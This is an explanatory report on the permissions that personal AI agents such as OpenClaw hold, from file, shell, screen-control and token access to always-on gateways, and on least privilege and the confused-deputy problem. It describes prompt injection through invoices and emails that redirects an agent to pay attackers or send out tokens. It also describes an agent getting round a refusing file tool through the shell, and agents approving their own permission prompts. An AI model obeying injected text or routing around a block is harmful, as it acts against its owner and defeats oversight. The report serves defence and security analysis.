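# Personal AI agents with excessive permissions: what they can reach, what stays after uninstalling, and how the risk is limited

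## What personal AI agents are and how they get their permissions

A personal AI agent is a program in which a language model acts for one person through tools such as a mailbox, files, a web browser and a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and leaves the user to decide what to do with it, an agent carries out actions itself, so somebody has to give it access to the things it acts on. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* treats broad access as necessary for the product to work, because a program cannot send email, change a calendar, delete files or run commands for its owner without permission to do so.

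OpenClaw is the best-known agent of this kind. It is free, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer or on a rented server, and users talk to it through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. In *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) traced its later names through the project's version history: CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. In the project's announcement of the final name, Steinberger said that lawyers for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had objected to "Clawd", and that "Moltbot" never sounded right. In February he announced that he was moving to OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation.

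OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. According to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), it contains work by 933 developers. Setup now begins with what is already on the computer, and the OpenClaw project's announcement mentions ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, local models and API keys (the codes that let a program use a paid online service). A new agent can therefore start out with credentials that its owner obtained for another purpose.

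### How a request becomes an action

A language model on its own can only produce text. The agent program around it runs in a loop, turning some of that text into actions.

When a message arrives, the agent program assembles the text the model will see, called the context. In OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this includes a base set of instructions, descriptions of add-ons and background files from the agent's working folder. The program sends the context to the model, which returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format. The programming tutorial site freeCodeCamp describes a tool call as the model naming a tool and the parameters to run it with. The program intercepts the call, checks that the parameters have the right form, and runs the tool. It then adds the result to the context and sends the updated context to the model. This repeats until the model returns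 a reply instead of another tool call.

So the program, not the model, opens files, using whatever permissions the program has. An agent with a cautious model is still powerful if its program has broad permissions. The check on parameters offers little protection because it covers only their form, so a well-formed command to delete a folder passes as easily as one to list its contents. OpenClaw lets plug-ins inspect a call and block it before it runs, but somebody has to install such a plug-in and decide what it should block.

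According to a tool list that Willison obtained from a running copy of OpenClaw in February 2026, the agent could read, write and edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), search the web, fetch pages and control a browser. The shell tool matters most because it lets the agent use almost any program on the machine, including programs that OpenClaw's developers don't know about.

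### One office task, step by step

Suppose a small business owner sends the agent a chat message from a phone, asking it to find the printer's March invoice, save it in the accounts folder, and reply that payment will go out on Friday. The table shows how the request moves through a typical set-up.

| Step | What the agent program does | Access it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | Collects the chat message and passes it to the model with its context | A login for the chat app; a key or subscription for the model |
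| Find the invoice | Searches the mailbox and returns the matches to the model | A token for the mail account; often the right to run a command-line mail program |
| Save it | Downloads the attachment and writes it to the accounts folder | The mail token again; the file rights of the user's account; on a Mac, possibly a separate grant for the Documents folder |
| Reply to the printer | Sends a message from the owner's address | A mail token that covers sending as well as reading |
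| Report back | Posts a confirmation in the chat | The chat login |

An agent can reach a mailbox in different ways, which require different permissions. In one screenshot on Willison's blog, OpenClaw searches Gmail by running a separate command-line program, so it needs shell access as well as the mail token. An agent without a mail token might open the mailbox in a browser where the owner is already signed in, or it might operate the mail program by moving the pointer and typing, which requires seeing the screen and controlling the keyboard and mouse. The owner makes the same request in each case, without mentioning the method or the permissions. Similarly, in the project's showcase for version 2.0, a user tells the agent that their brother has just sent a question about an iPad, and the agent finds the receipt in the user's email and sends the brother the answer.

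### Four layers of permission

The access in that table comes from four sources, and a user who deals with one still has to deal with the other three.

Every program runs under an operating system account and by default can open most of what the account's owner can. On an ordinary laptop, that means documents, photos, downloads and the settings of other programs. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this level of access among the features that set OpenClaw apart from a conventional chatbot, because a plain-language sentence can become a command on the local system. The long-established remedy is to give the agent its own account, which starts with an empty home folder, and the agent's owner chooses what to put there.

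Administrator rights, or root rights on macOS and Linux, let a program change the system itself, for example by installing software for every user or reading other users' files. A personal agent can do most office work without them. OpenClaw's Mac app sets itself up for a single user, and the agent needs an administrator password mainly for more ambitious setups, such as running as a system-wide service, which an unofficial guide from Implexa describes. Withholding administrator rights protects the machine and its other users, but it gives little protection to the invoices, contracts and saved logins that an intruder would want. These mostly belong to the user's own account, and a program running under that account can already reach them.

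Modern operating systems add privacy permissions, which restrict a program even when it runs under the user's own account. OpenClaw's *macOS permissions* describes how these work on a Mac. Accessibility lets a program operate the windows and buttons of other programs, Event Posting lets it send clicks and keystrokes, and Screen Recording lets it capture what is on the screen. macOS stores each grant separately, so an agent can sometimes take a screenshot but fail to click on anything in it. Separate controls cover the camera, location, devices on the local network, and the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. Other agents rely on the same permissions. Computer control in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code is off by default, and a Mac user who enables it must then grant both Accessibility and Screen Recording.

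macOS ties each privacy permission to a program, which it recognises by its code signature, identifier and location on the disk. OpenClaw runs on Node, which runs JavaScript programs, and a user may give the Accessibility permission to Node instead of to the OpenClaw app. Any other JavaScript package that runs through the same copy of Node may then gain control of the screen. The project advises users to remove Node's Accessibility entry and grant the permission to a signed app.

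Tokens for online accounts differ from all of these because the computer does not enforce them. A token is a stored credential that lets a program use an account without the password. The mail or chat service issues it, decides what it covers (such as reading only, or reading and sending) and accepts it until it expires or somebody cancels it. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists where the agent keeps them. The main configuration file may contain tokens, a credentials folder holds the WhatsApp login, and databases hold the logins for model providers and connected services. Some of these are refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire, so one sign-in can last a very long time. The project tells users to assume that anything in OpenClaw's data folder "may contain secrets or private data". Conversation records are also sensitive, since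 they can include file contents and passwords that a user pasted into the chat.

OpenClaw recommends setting file permissions so that only the owner's account can read this folder. This keeps out other people who use the computer, but not other programs running under the same account. It also doesn't stop someone from using a token that has already been copied off the machine, because many services accept a token from any computer.

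One layer can also substitute for another, so what an agent can do depends on all four together. An agent that has no mail token but controls the screen can use a mailbox through a browser window that is already signed in. An agent that has a shell but no screen access may find a usable token in a file.

### Why the agent stays on and keeps its credentials

Some agents don't run around the clock. Anthropic added scheduled tasks to Cowork, its agent for general office work, in February 2026. The tasks ran only while the computer was awake and the desktop app was open. Willison called this an important limitation and said scheduling was one of the main attractions of OpenClaw and its imitators.

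OpenClaw avoids the limitation with a background process, the gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single process that holds the connections to all the chat apps and keeps running because a message may arrive at any time. Timed jobs also run inside the gateway and, according to the OpenClaw project, start only while it is running. The examples in OpenClaw's *Automation* include a report at nine every morning, an inbox check every 30 minutes and a job that starts when a particular sender's email arrives. Users can also write standing orders, which give the agent permanent authority over some area of work. The program loads these orders into every session.

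A process like this has to start automatically. On a Mac, the OpenClaw app registers the gateway with the operating system, which launches it at login and restarts it after a crash. OpenClaw's *Daemon* describes commands that do the equivalent on Linux and Windows. The resulting start-up entry is separate from the program's own files, so an incomplete uninstallation can leave the service behind.

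The same design requires stored credentials. When the agent checks the inbox at three in the morning, nobody is awake to type a password or approve a login, so the agent must already hold a working token. Access that a user grants for one task then stays valid at every hour and for every later task.

An always-on agent could still wait for approval before doing anything serious. Trend Micro, which sells products for monitoring such software, compared how OpenClaw and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent handle approval. ChatGPT Agent typically needs the user's confirmation before it sends an email, and it refuses to make bank transfers. OpenClaw did not require confirmation, and could proceed alone once a user had set its goals and permissions. Users can add approval steps, and OpenClaw's *Security* describes the project's defaults as conservative. But if a task scheduled overnight has to wait until morning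 for approval, there is little point in scheduling it, so it is easy to see why people switch approvals off.

### Prompt injection, skills, sandboxes and least privilege

Prompt injection is text in a message, page or file that a model treats as an instruction even though it did not come from the user. The agent's loop puts the printer's invoice into the same context as the owner's request, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which text it should follow as instructions. A sentence in the invoice could therefore redirect the agent to another action, which the program would carry out with the owner's permissions. The OpenClaw project warns that emails, attachments, web pages and search results can all carry such instructions even when only the owner can message the agent. In January 2026, Steinberger described prompt injection as unsolved across the industry.

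A skill is an add-on folder that teaches an agent how to do a particular job. OpenClaw's *Skills* defines it as a file of written instructions, which may come with supporting scripts. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, lists handling documents, scheduling appointments and managing email as typical uses. Anyone can look for skills in ClawHub, the OpenClaw project's public registry. The project advises treating third-party skills as untrusted code and reading them before enabling them. An owner can limit which skills an agent sees, but this does not limit what it can run in the shell, so an agent without the email skill can still run an email program if one is on the machine.

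A sandbox is an enclosed environment that restricts which files, networks and programs a process can use. In OpenClaw it is optional. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, tools run directly on the computer when the sandbox is off, and the gateway stays outside the sandbox even when it is on. The project acknowledges that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary", but it can still be strict. The standard container that the project describes has no network connection and a read-only system disk. A command-line mail program inside that container could not reach the mail server, so an owner who wants the agent to fetch invoices from the inbox has to give the container network access or run the mail program outside it.

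Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the access its current task requires. For the invoice, the agent would get permission to read one email, write to one folder and send one reply, and that permission would end when the job is done. The typical set-up gives the agent access to the whole mailbox, most of the user's files and a shell for as long as it remains installed. Carelessness explains part of this gap. The rest is harder to remove because least privilege requires knowing the task when the permissions are set, and people install a personal agent to give it tasks they have not thought of yet.

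## Software documentation: the access agents ask for

The OpenClaw project openly documents how far a new installation departs from least privilege. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the sandbox is off by default, and shell commands run without a prompt on the computer that hosts the gateway. Owners who want the stricter setup a company would expect have to configure it.

OpenClaw introduced the no-prompt default in early April 2026, when its notes for version 2026.4.2 announced that commands on the host would default to "YOLO mode", its name for running them without approval. ZeroClaw, another personal agent, instead starts in a supervised mode that runs low-risk operations, asks about medium-risk ones and blocks high-risk ones, according to *The security model* in its documentation. Kilo's *Exec Approvals*, part of the manual for a service built on OpenClaw, gives "deny" as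 the default, so the agent can run nothing on the host until its owner lists the permitted commands. A personal agent can evidently ship with a stricter default, if its developers accept that owners will have more to set up and more prompts to answer.

OpenClaw owners can choose a stricter setting too. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* describes five modes for shell commands.

| Mode | What happens to a shell command |
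|---|---|
| Deny | OpenClaw blocks it |
| Allowlist | It runs if it matches the owner's list of permitted commands; otherwise OpenClaw blocks it |
| Ask | It runs if it matches the list; otherwise the owner decides |
| Auto | It runs if it matches the list; otherwise a model reviews it and allows it once, refuses it or passes it to the owner |
| Full (the default) | It runs, ordinarily without a prompt |

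OpenClaw's advice is more cautious than its default. *Permission modes* recommends "auto" for coding agents that need useful access to the host, and the July 2026 edition of *Exec approvals* recommended allowlists where possible.

Some of the other restrictions do less than their names suggest. OpenClaw warns that an agent can still create, change and delete files through the shell after its tools for writing and editing files are switched off, so an owner who wants a read-only agent has to take away the shell as well. In August 2026, OpenClaw added permission modes for individual sessions, including a read-only mode that disables both the shell and the file-changing tools. However, the release notes, *v2026.8.1*, state that existing sessions keep their previous behaviour, and new sessions follow the owner's general settings unless somebody picks a mode. An installation that nobody has adjusted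 therefore still runs commands without asking.

An agent with full access can also change OpenClaw itself. According to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, such an agent can request a lasting change, such as a new plug-in or a newly configured service, and OpenClaw applies it without human approval if the change is of a permitted kind. A model cannot approve an increase in its own permissions. But plug-ins run inside the gateway process, and OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* tells owners to treat them as trusted code.

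### What the Mac app can request

The Mac app handles more permissions than the invoice task would need. In April 2026 OpenClaw listed notifications, Accessibility, Screen Recording, the microphone, speech recognition and Automation, which lets one program send commands to another. With the right permissions, the agent can take photos and video clips, capture or record the screen, operate other programs and run shell commands. OpenClaw also gives the agent a record of its current permissions, so that it can tell which of these actions will work.

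Installing OpenClaw doesn't grant it any of the privacy permissions. To allow screen control, the owner has to turn on OpenClaw's own switch and then give the app Accessibility, Event Posting and Screen Recording permissions in macOS. OpenClaw asks for confirmation before it enables screen control, the camera or continuous listening, with Cancel selected by default. The shell has no comparable step by default. It can reach most of the owner's documents and, through stored tokens, some of the owner's online accounts, so the number of prompts is a poor guide to how much access the owner is giving.

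An agent with screen control might also click "Allow" on its own request. The current edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* says the Mac app guards against this by keeping its approval panels out of the agent's screenshots and refusing the agent's clicks while a request is waiting. These protections do not cover browser automation or other companies' automation tools on the same machine. The project advises owners against combining approval prompts with unrestricted screen control for a model they do not trust.

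### One permission for every script

An Accessibility permission given to Node can cover every script that Node runs. A JavaScript package is a set of text files, so macOS identifies Node as the process requesting access. When a script triggers a request for Accessibility, the entry in System Settings may therefore read "node". According to OpenClaw's documentation, installation tools such as Homebrew and npm can lead to this.

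If the owner later installs a small JavaScript tool that renames photographs and runs it through that copy of Node, the tool may be able to click and type in the mail program or in a browser window with a bank account open. The owner never agreed to this, but macOS may not show a prompt because that copy of Node already has permission. Like most programs, the photo tool could read the owner's files without the Accessibility permission, which adds control over windows where the owner has already signed in.

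Granting Accessibility to the signed OpenClaw app instead avoids the problem, but it recurs with other permissions. On recent versions of macOS, a gateway running in the background may need permission to reach printers and other devices on the local network. OpenClaw tells users to find the matching entry, "often `node`", and allow it. Access to the Documents folder raises a similar difficulty because the user has to grant it to whichever program handles the files. That may be the Terminal app, which the owner also uses to run many other things. If the files are moved into the agent's own working folder, no folder grant is needed.

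The list in System Settings can also show access that an agent doesn't currently have. An Accessibility entry may look enabled when macOS has tied it to an older build of the app, in which case the user has to remove the entry and add it again. Someone checking what an agent can do needs to know which program each entry refers to and whether the grant still works. An entry for Node isn't necessarily tied to OpenClaw, so it can remain after OpenClaw is removed.

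### Do agents have more access than their users?

An ordinary installation of a personal agent does not need permissions far beyond a human user's, although this is a common complaint. On a Mac, the gateway runs as a service of the owner's account, so it can open the owner's files but not those of other people who use the computer. Unlike a person at the keyboard, it needs permission from macOS to look at the screen or press a button, so in that respect it starts with less access than the owner.

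The critical study *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority, and that the agent has no lower privilege level for handling text from strangers. The title refers figuratively to the processor's most privileged mode, which is normally reserved for the core of the operating system.

Two of OpenClaw's terms can also be mistaken for administrator rights on the computer. An "elevated" command runs on the host, outside the sandbox, but not as an administrator. The "operator.admin" role, which full access requires, applies only within OpenClaw.

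Besides installing a system-wide service, a few other jobs require administrator rights, such as creating a separate account for the agent. OpenClaw's example of clearing stale privacy permissions also uses an administrator command. The owner can do all of these by hand, once, without giving the agent a password. Leaving the agent with administrator rights afterwards only spares the owner some prompts when it installs software. Some people seem to run agents this way, since the August release notes include a fix for sessions running as root. But those sessions may have been inside containers, where root gives much less access than on a laptop.

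According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent shares the authority its owner has given it. A colleague in a Slack channel may be able to ask the agent for a file on the owner's laptop without having a login for it. By default, an agent outside the sandbox can also read the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway, including those with other people. An owner can run the gateway on a rented server and pair it with a Mac at home. Pairing approves the connection but not each command that follows, and OpenClaw describes the result as remote code execution on that Mac.

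An agent and its owner use the same permissions differently, even on a single computer. The owner can read mail, edit files and operate a bank's website, but does these things one or two at a time and stops at night. The agent can do all of them at any hour. It can also act much faster. A shell command can copy a folder before anyone has read a notification about it. The speed depends on the method, however. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* notes that fetching Slack messages through a direct connection takes seconds, while finding them on the screen takes much longer.

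Most importantly, an agent may act on a sentence that someone other than its user wrote. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when an outsider induces it to use legitimate authority that the outsider lacks. Li and colleagues classify prompt injection as an example of this problem. The complaint about excessive permissions is more accurate if it is about control, because an agent usually has its user's permissions and can end up using them for someone else.

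### The case for one trusted operator

OpenClaw defends its defaults on the grounds that each gateway is meant for one person, or for a team whose members trust each other. The project says people who do not trust each other should have separate gateways, ideally under separate operating system accounts or on separate computers. Within that arrangement, it calls running commands without prompts "intentional UX" (a deliberate user-experience choice) and does not treat it as a vulnerability.

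A reasonable argument for this is that a prompt for each command mostly interrupts an owner who has already asked for the work, and people who see dozens of prompts tend to stop reading them. OpenClaw describes approvals as a way to reduce accidents, does not claim they would stop a determined attacker, and directs owners who need a firm boundary to sandboxes and separate machines. On this view, an owner who switches on prompts and changes nothing else could feel more protected than they are.

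By the same reasoning, the project closes security reports that show only prompt injection, unless the attack also gets past a login, a policy or the sandbox. This is a sensible way to sort bug reports, because no developer can fix a model's susceptibility to injected text with an ordinary patch. However, an attack can succeed against a default installation without counting as a vulnerability in OpenClaw, because with no sandbox or restrictive policy switched on, an injected instruction has little to get past.

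Critics reply that trusting the operator is not enough, because the operator is not the only source of instructions. A trustworthy owner can still receive an invoice from a criminal. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to agents being designed to treat the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating systems are designed to allow for the possibility that a running program may be hostile. They cite similar views from Zhang and colleagues, who object that agents hold this authority without a trusted mediator checking each access, and from Pirch and colleagues, who examined four assistants of the OpenClaw type and found that several protections failed in practice.

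The OpenClaw project concedes much of this in its own advice. It tells owners to decide who may contact the agent, then where it may act, and to "assume the model can be manipulated", so that manipulation does limited damage. The default settings partly cover the first step, since the gateway initially accepts only local connections. They fall short of the advice on limiting damage, because they do very little once hostile text has reached the model through a permitted route such as the inbox. The single-operator model is a fair answer to complaints that OpenClaw does not separate hostile users from one another, but it is a weak answer to prompt injection.

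### Comparing agents with operating systems

*Ring-0 by Default*, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, is the most systematic version of the criticism. They checked five agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT) for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from standard operating system textbooks. They did not check OpenClaw. They used product documentation, source code where it was open, and earlier research.

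Li and colleagues found equivalents that worked in essentially the same way for only 11 of the 116. Another 65 were missing, mostly protections such as separate privilege levels and records that the program being inspected cannot alter. A further 26 existed in a weakened form that relied on the model following instructions or on a check that the agent could bypass. The researchers consider this weakened group the most dangerous because the system appears to be protected.

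An old test for the part of a system that checks access sets three requirements for a protection: nothing may bypass the check, the program it controls must not be able to alter it, and it must be simple enough for somebody to verify. A rule in the agent's written instructions fails all three, since it enters the model alongside the untrusted text it should control. OpenClaw's command approvals do better because ordinary code outside the model enforces them. But they apply only to commands, and an agent with screen control may be able to get the same result by clicking.

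Thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI tested 25 of the mechanisms. The researchers ran each agent in a fresh container without internet access. In one experiment, an agent's file tool refused to write to a location, but the agent completed the write through the shell. The OpenClaw project describes the same weakness in its own shell tool. In another experiment, a model meant to judge the agent's actions received text that the agent controlled. OpenClaw's "auto" mode also uses a model as a reviewer. Its developers anticipated the problem, and the mode refuses commands that contain text addressed to the reviewer, but the reviewer still has to read material that an outsider may have influenced.

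The count of 65 missing mechanisms gives the same weight to a missing limit on memory use as to a missing barrier between privilege levels, and it includes some mechanisms a home user may never need. The computer's real operating system still protects other accounts and its own core from the agent. Li and colleagues based 84 of their verdicts on analysis alone and did not measure how often attacks succeed. The paper is strong evidence that agents have few internal barriers, but it does not establish how much harm results from each missing one.

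### Claude's approvals for each application

In Claude Code on a Mac, Claude needs the user's approval for each program it controls on the screen, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. When Claude first needs a program during a session, a prompt names the program, lists any extra access such as the clipboard, and gives the number of other programs that Claude Code will hide while Claude works. The user can allow or refuse, and an approval ends with the session.

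Approving some programs gives Claude access to much more than the program itself, and the approval prompt includes a warning in these cases. A terminal is labeled as equivalent to shell access, and Finder, the Mac's file manager, as able to read or write any file. Claude's control also varies by program. Through this route, it can view a browser but not operate it, click but not type in a terminal, and fully control most other programs. In Cowork, Anthropic blocks investment and cryptocurrency programs by default, and users can add other programs to a blocklist.

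For the invoice task, a user could approve only the mail program, which is much closer to least privilege than a general grant to operate the screen. But the agent still uses the same macOS Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions, which do not distinguish between target programs. Anthropic's software enforces the per-program limits, so they depend on that software working properly.

They also cover only one of the ways Claude can act. Claude tries direct connections to services first, and it can use a browser through a separate extension with its own settings. Anthropic warns that under one of these settings, "Skip all approvals", Claude does not pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. A browser that is view-only for screen control may therefore be fully usable through the extension.

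Programs also affect each other. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. In its example, Claude clicks a link in an email, and Chrome may open even though the user never approved it. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. The prompt controls only which programs Claude may operate, so the user still has to trust what Claude does inside them. Permission to use the mail program, for instance, covers the whole mailbox, not only the printer's invoice.

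### How people actually configure the software

Manuals describe what a program does with particular settings, but they do not show how many people use each setting. With OpenClaw, it is hard to infer even one machine's effective settings from the manual, because they depend on the general configuration, a separate policy on the computer that runs the commands, the session mode and the state of the sandbox. The stricter of the first two usually applies, but a session with full access is an exception. OpenClaw therefore includes commands that work out and print the effective settings. Even these reports can be wrong, as the August release notes list a fix that made the program report the actual approval defaults on connected Macs.

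The documentation also changes quickly. In September 2026, *Tool and agent permissions* described a default that kept OpenClaw's file-patching tool inside the agent's working folder. By November, *Session permission modes* described a default that let the same tool write outside it. An owner who had read only the older page could be wrong about where the tool can write in a newer installation.

Tests by Li and colleagues give some idea of what reading documentation can miss. Of the 25 mechanisms they tested, 16 behaved as their analysis predicted, seven needed a more precise description and two needed a different verdict. They chose cases that documentation could not settle, so the error rate is probably lower for clearer cases.

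It is unclear how many OpenClaw owners keep the default settings. People often keep defaults, but those who install OpenClaw include programmers who may well run it in a container, and others who may have loosened its restrictions further to stop an overnight job from failing. OpenClaw lists "personal agent (full access, no sandbox)" among common patterns but gives no figures. Finding out how common it is would require counting real installations, and an internet scan would miss gateways that accept only local connections.

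## Theory: why one compromised agent can expose a whole system

Working out how much damage OpenClaw's default settings would allow does not require knowing how many owners keep them. The main ideas come from the 1970s and 1980s, when computer scientists were trying to protect machines that many people shared.

### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is useful even when there is no attacker. It also leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. Least privilege doesn't prevent the error, however.

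Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply to personal agents. The first is that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually gets reported because it shuts somebody out, while a mistake in a rule that blocks access may go unnoticed because it lets somebody in. By default, however, OpenClaw gives shell commands full access. The second principle is that protections should be easy enough for people to use routinely, and an approval prompt for every command is not. The two principles can therefore conflict. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles "serve best as warnings", so a design that violates one needs careful review but is not necessarily flawed.

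The word "job" in their definition is hard to apply because owners rarely know an agent's future tasks when they set its permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a known task is hard to turn into exact permissions. A request to summarise and send a report states a goal, but it doesn't list the permitted files, the recipients or a time limit. An ordinary token that allows a program to read files doesn't supply these limits either, since it doesn't record which task the reading is for. Somebody has to translate the request into limits, and if a model does this, a manipulated prompt may lead it to request more access than the task needs.

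### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so it let the compiler write to the directory that held the statistics file. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

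The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, but no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two. Some programs needed more than two sources of authority, though, and the rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

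Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder had described as unforgeable tickets. A capability identifies a file and authorises whoever holds it to use that file. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without already holding one.

A personal agent that reads email is in much the same position as the compiler, because it holds its owner's authority and takes in text from strangers. If that text redirects the agent, the service that carries out the action may be unable to detect it. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent but omits the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and nothing to show that a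 stranger's email prompted the request.

The comparison is inexact because the compiler's programmers knew which authority they meant to use for each file and only lacked a way to express it. A language model receives the owner's request and the stranger's text together and picks its next step probabilistically, so there may be no clear intention for the software to express. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and impact of this one. Capabilities still help, because an agent whose only capability is for one folder can misuse that folder but cannot open another, however badly the text has misled it.

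Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the term "confused deputy". *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for cases in which a user lacks a right that the agent has, such as when a colleague gets a file from the owner's laptop by asking the agent in Slack. The paper defines indirect prompt injection separately, as an agent following instructions from an unauthorised source and taking an action that does not serve the user's task. Hardy's description covers both, but the distinction matters in practice. Checking who is asking can stop the colleague but not the invoice attack, because in that case the owner is the one asking.

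Developers often leave the model to decide whether an action is authorised. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the agent-building toolkits LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limited which tools a model could call, but none required a check on whether the specific values in a call were allowed, though developers can add one. A payment tool without this check would accept an attacker's account number if it was in the correct format. The audit did not include OpenClaw, whose built-in check on tool calls also covers only their format.

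David C recommends that designers judge the impact of prompt injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This requires working out everything the attacker could reach through those tools.

### Calculating reach

An agent's direct permissions are only part of what it may be able to reach. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this by asking whether a user named O'Hara could in any way access a certain file. To answer, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on.

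Stored credentials create a similar chain. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or trigger, either directly or through credentials it can obtain. To calculate it, start with the direct access, find the credentials there, and add whatever they open. Then look for credentials in the additions, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. In symbols:

R₀ = everything the agent can access directly

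Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ everything that credentials obtainable from Rₖ open

The symbol ∪ combines the two sets. The reach is the set we have once it stops growing, which mathematicians call a closure. If the list of files and accounts is fixed, the set must stop growing eventually. "Obtainable" includes credentials that do not exist yet. Many services reset a password by emailing a link, so a program that can read the mailbox can often open accounts whose passwords are not stored on the computer.

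In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a florist is choosing between two ways of setting up an agent. In the first, the agent can read one email thread of six messages and reply to the people in it. The thread contains no credentials and the agent cannot see any other mail, so the first round adds nothing to its reach, which is those six messages and the right to reply.

In the second, the agent has the whole mailbox, the florist's files and a command line.

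| Round | What the agent can newly reach | Emails, files and records so far | Online accounts so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20,000 emails, 5,000 files and the mail account | 25,000 | 1 |
| 1 | Saved tokens open the cloud storage, accounting and web hosting accounts, with 15,400 items; password-reset emails open five shopping accounts, with 600 | 41,000 | 9 |
| 2 | A spreadsheet in the cloud storage contains the payroll password; a settings file at the web host contains the customer database password; together they open 4,000 records | 45,000 | 11 |
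| 3 | Nothing | 45,000 | 11 |

The florist gave the agent access to one online account, but the agent can reach eleven. The totals depend entirely on the invented inputs, but the way one credential leads to another does not. Suppose the florist moves the three saved tokens to a place the agent cannot read, and those three services require a code from a phone before they reset a password. The agent then loses access to five accounts: cloud storage, accounting and hosting, plus payroll and the customer database, which it could reach only through those three. It can still reach six accounts and 25,600 items.

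Taking away the command line might achieve less than the florist expects. The agent would lose one way of using the tokens, but if it could still read them and send email, an attacker could make it email the tokens out. The attacker could then use them from another computer.

An agent's reach can also extend through other programs. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) models several agents as points in a network, with a link wherever one can write what another reads. If the florist's agent saves files to a folder that a bookkeeper's agent opens, a hostile instruction could pass between them, so a cautious estimate of the first agent's reach includes the second agent's permissions. Parisel calls this exposure and does not claim that every link carries an attack. The links also depend on a threshold that the organisation's security staff choose. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust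 and authorisation in agents, describes a simpler version that counts every resource one user or program can access in a map of permissions.

Each of these calculations describes permissions at one moment, but programs on a real computer create files and change permissions all the time. A florist who connects a new service to the mailbox has to do the calculation again. Parisel cites Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who showed that it is generally hard to decide whether somebody could ever acquire a given right unless the system restricts how rights can change.

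### Cumulative privilege drift

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, take a different approach. Their formal model, published in June 2026, measures how much access an agent gains while it handles a request. It divides the work into stages, such as receiving a message, reasoning about it and running a tool, and gives the system a privilege score at each stage:

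privilege = α × (number of accessible credentials) + β × log(number of possible actions + 1)

Credentials include tokens, API keys and login cookies. Actions include file operations, shell commands, network calls and installing skills. The logarithm makes each extra action count for less than the one before. The constants α and β set the relative weight of credentials and actions. Cumulative privilege drift is the sum of the changes in this score from one stage to the next. A positive total counts as a violation unless a policy has authorised it.

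Each stage begins where the last one ended, so the sum reduces to the final score minus the starting score. Despite its name, the measure does not capture anything that happened in between. If an agent picks up a key, uses it and loses access to it before the end, the drift is zero.

The weights α and β are meant to reflect the relative risk of credentials and actions, but the paper doesn't estimate them from data or give their values. Different weights can change which attack looks worse. Suppose one attack gains a single credential and another raises the number of possible actions from one to seven. With natural logarithms, the first adds α to the score and the second adds about 1.39β. The second attack scores higher if the weights are equal, but the first scores higher if α is twice β. The formula also counts a key for a weather service the same as a token for a bank, and it counts the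 whole shell as one action.

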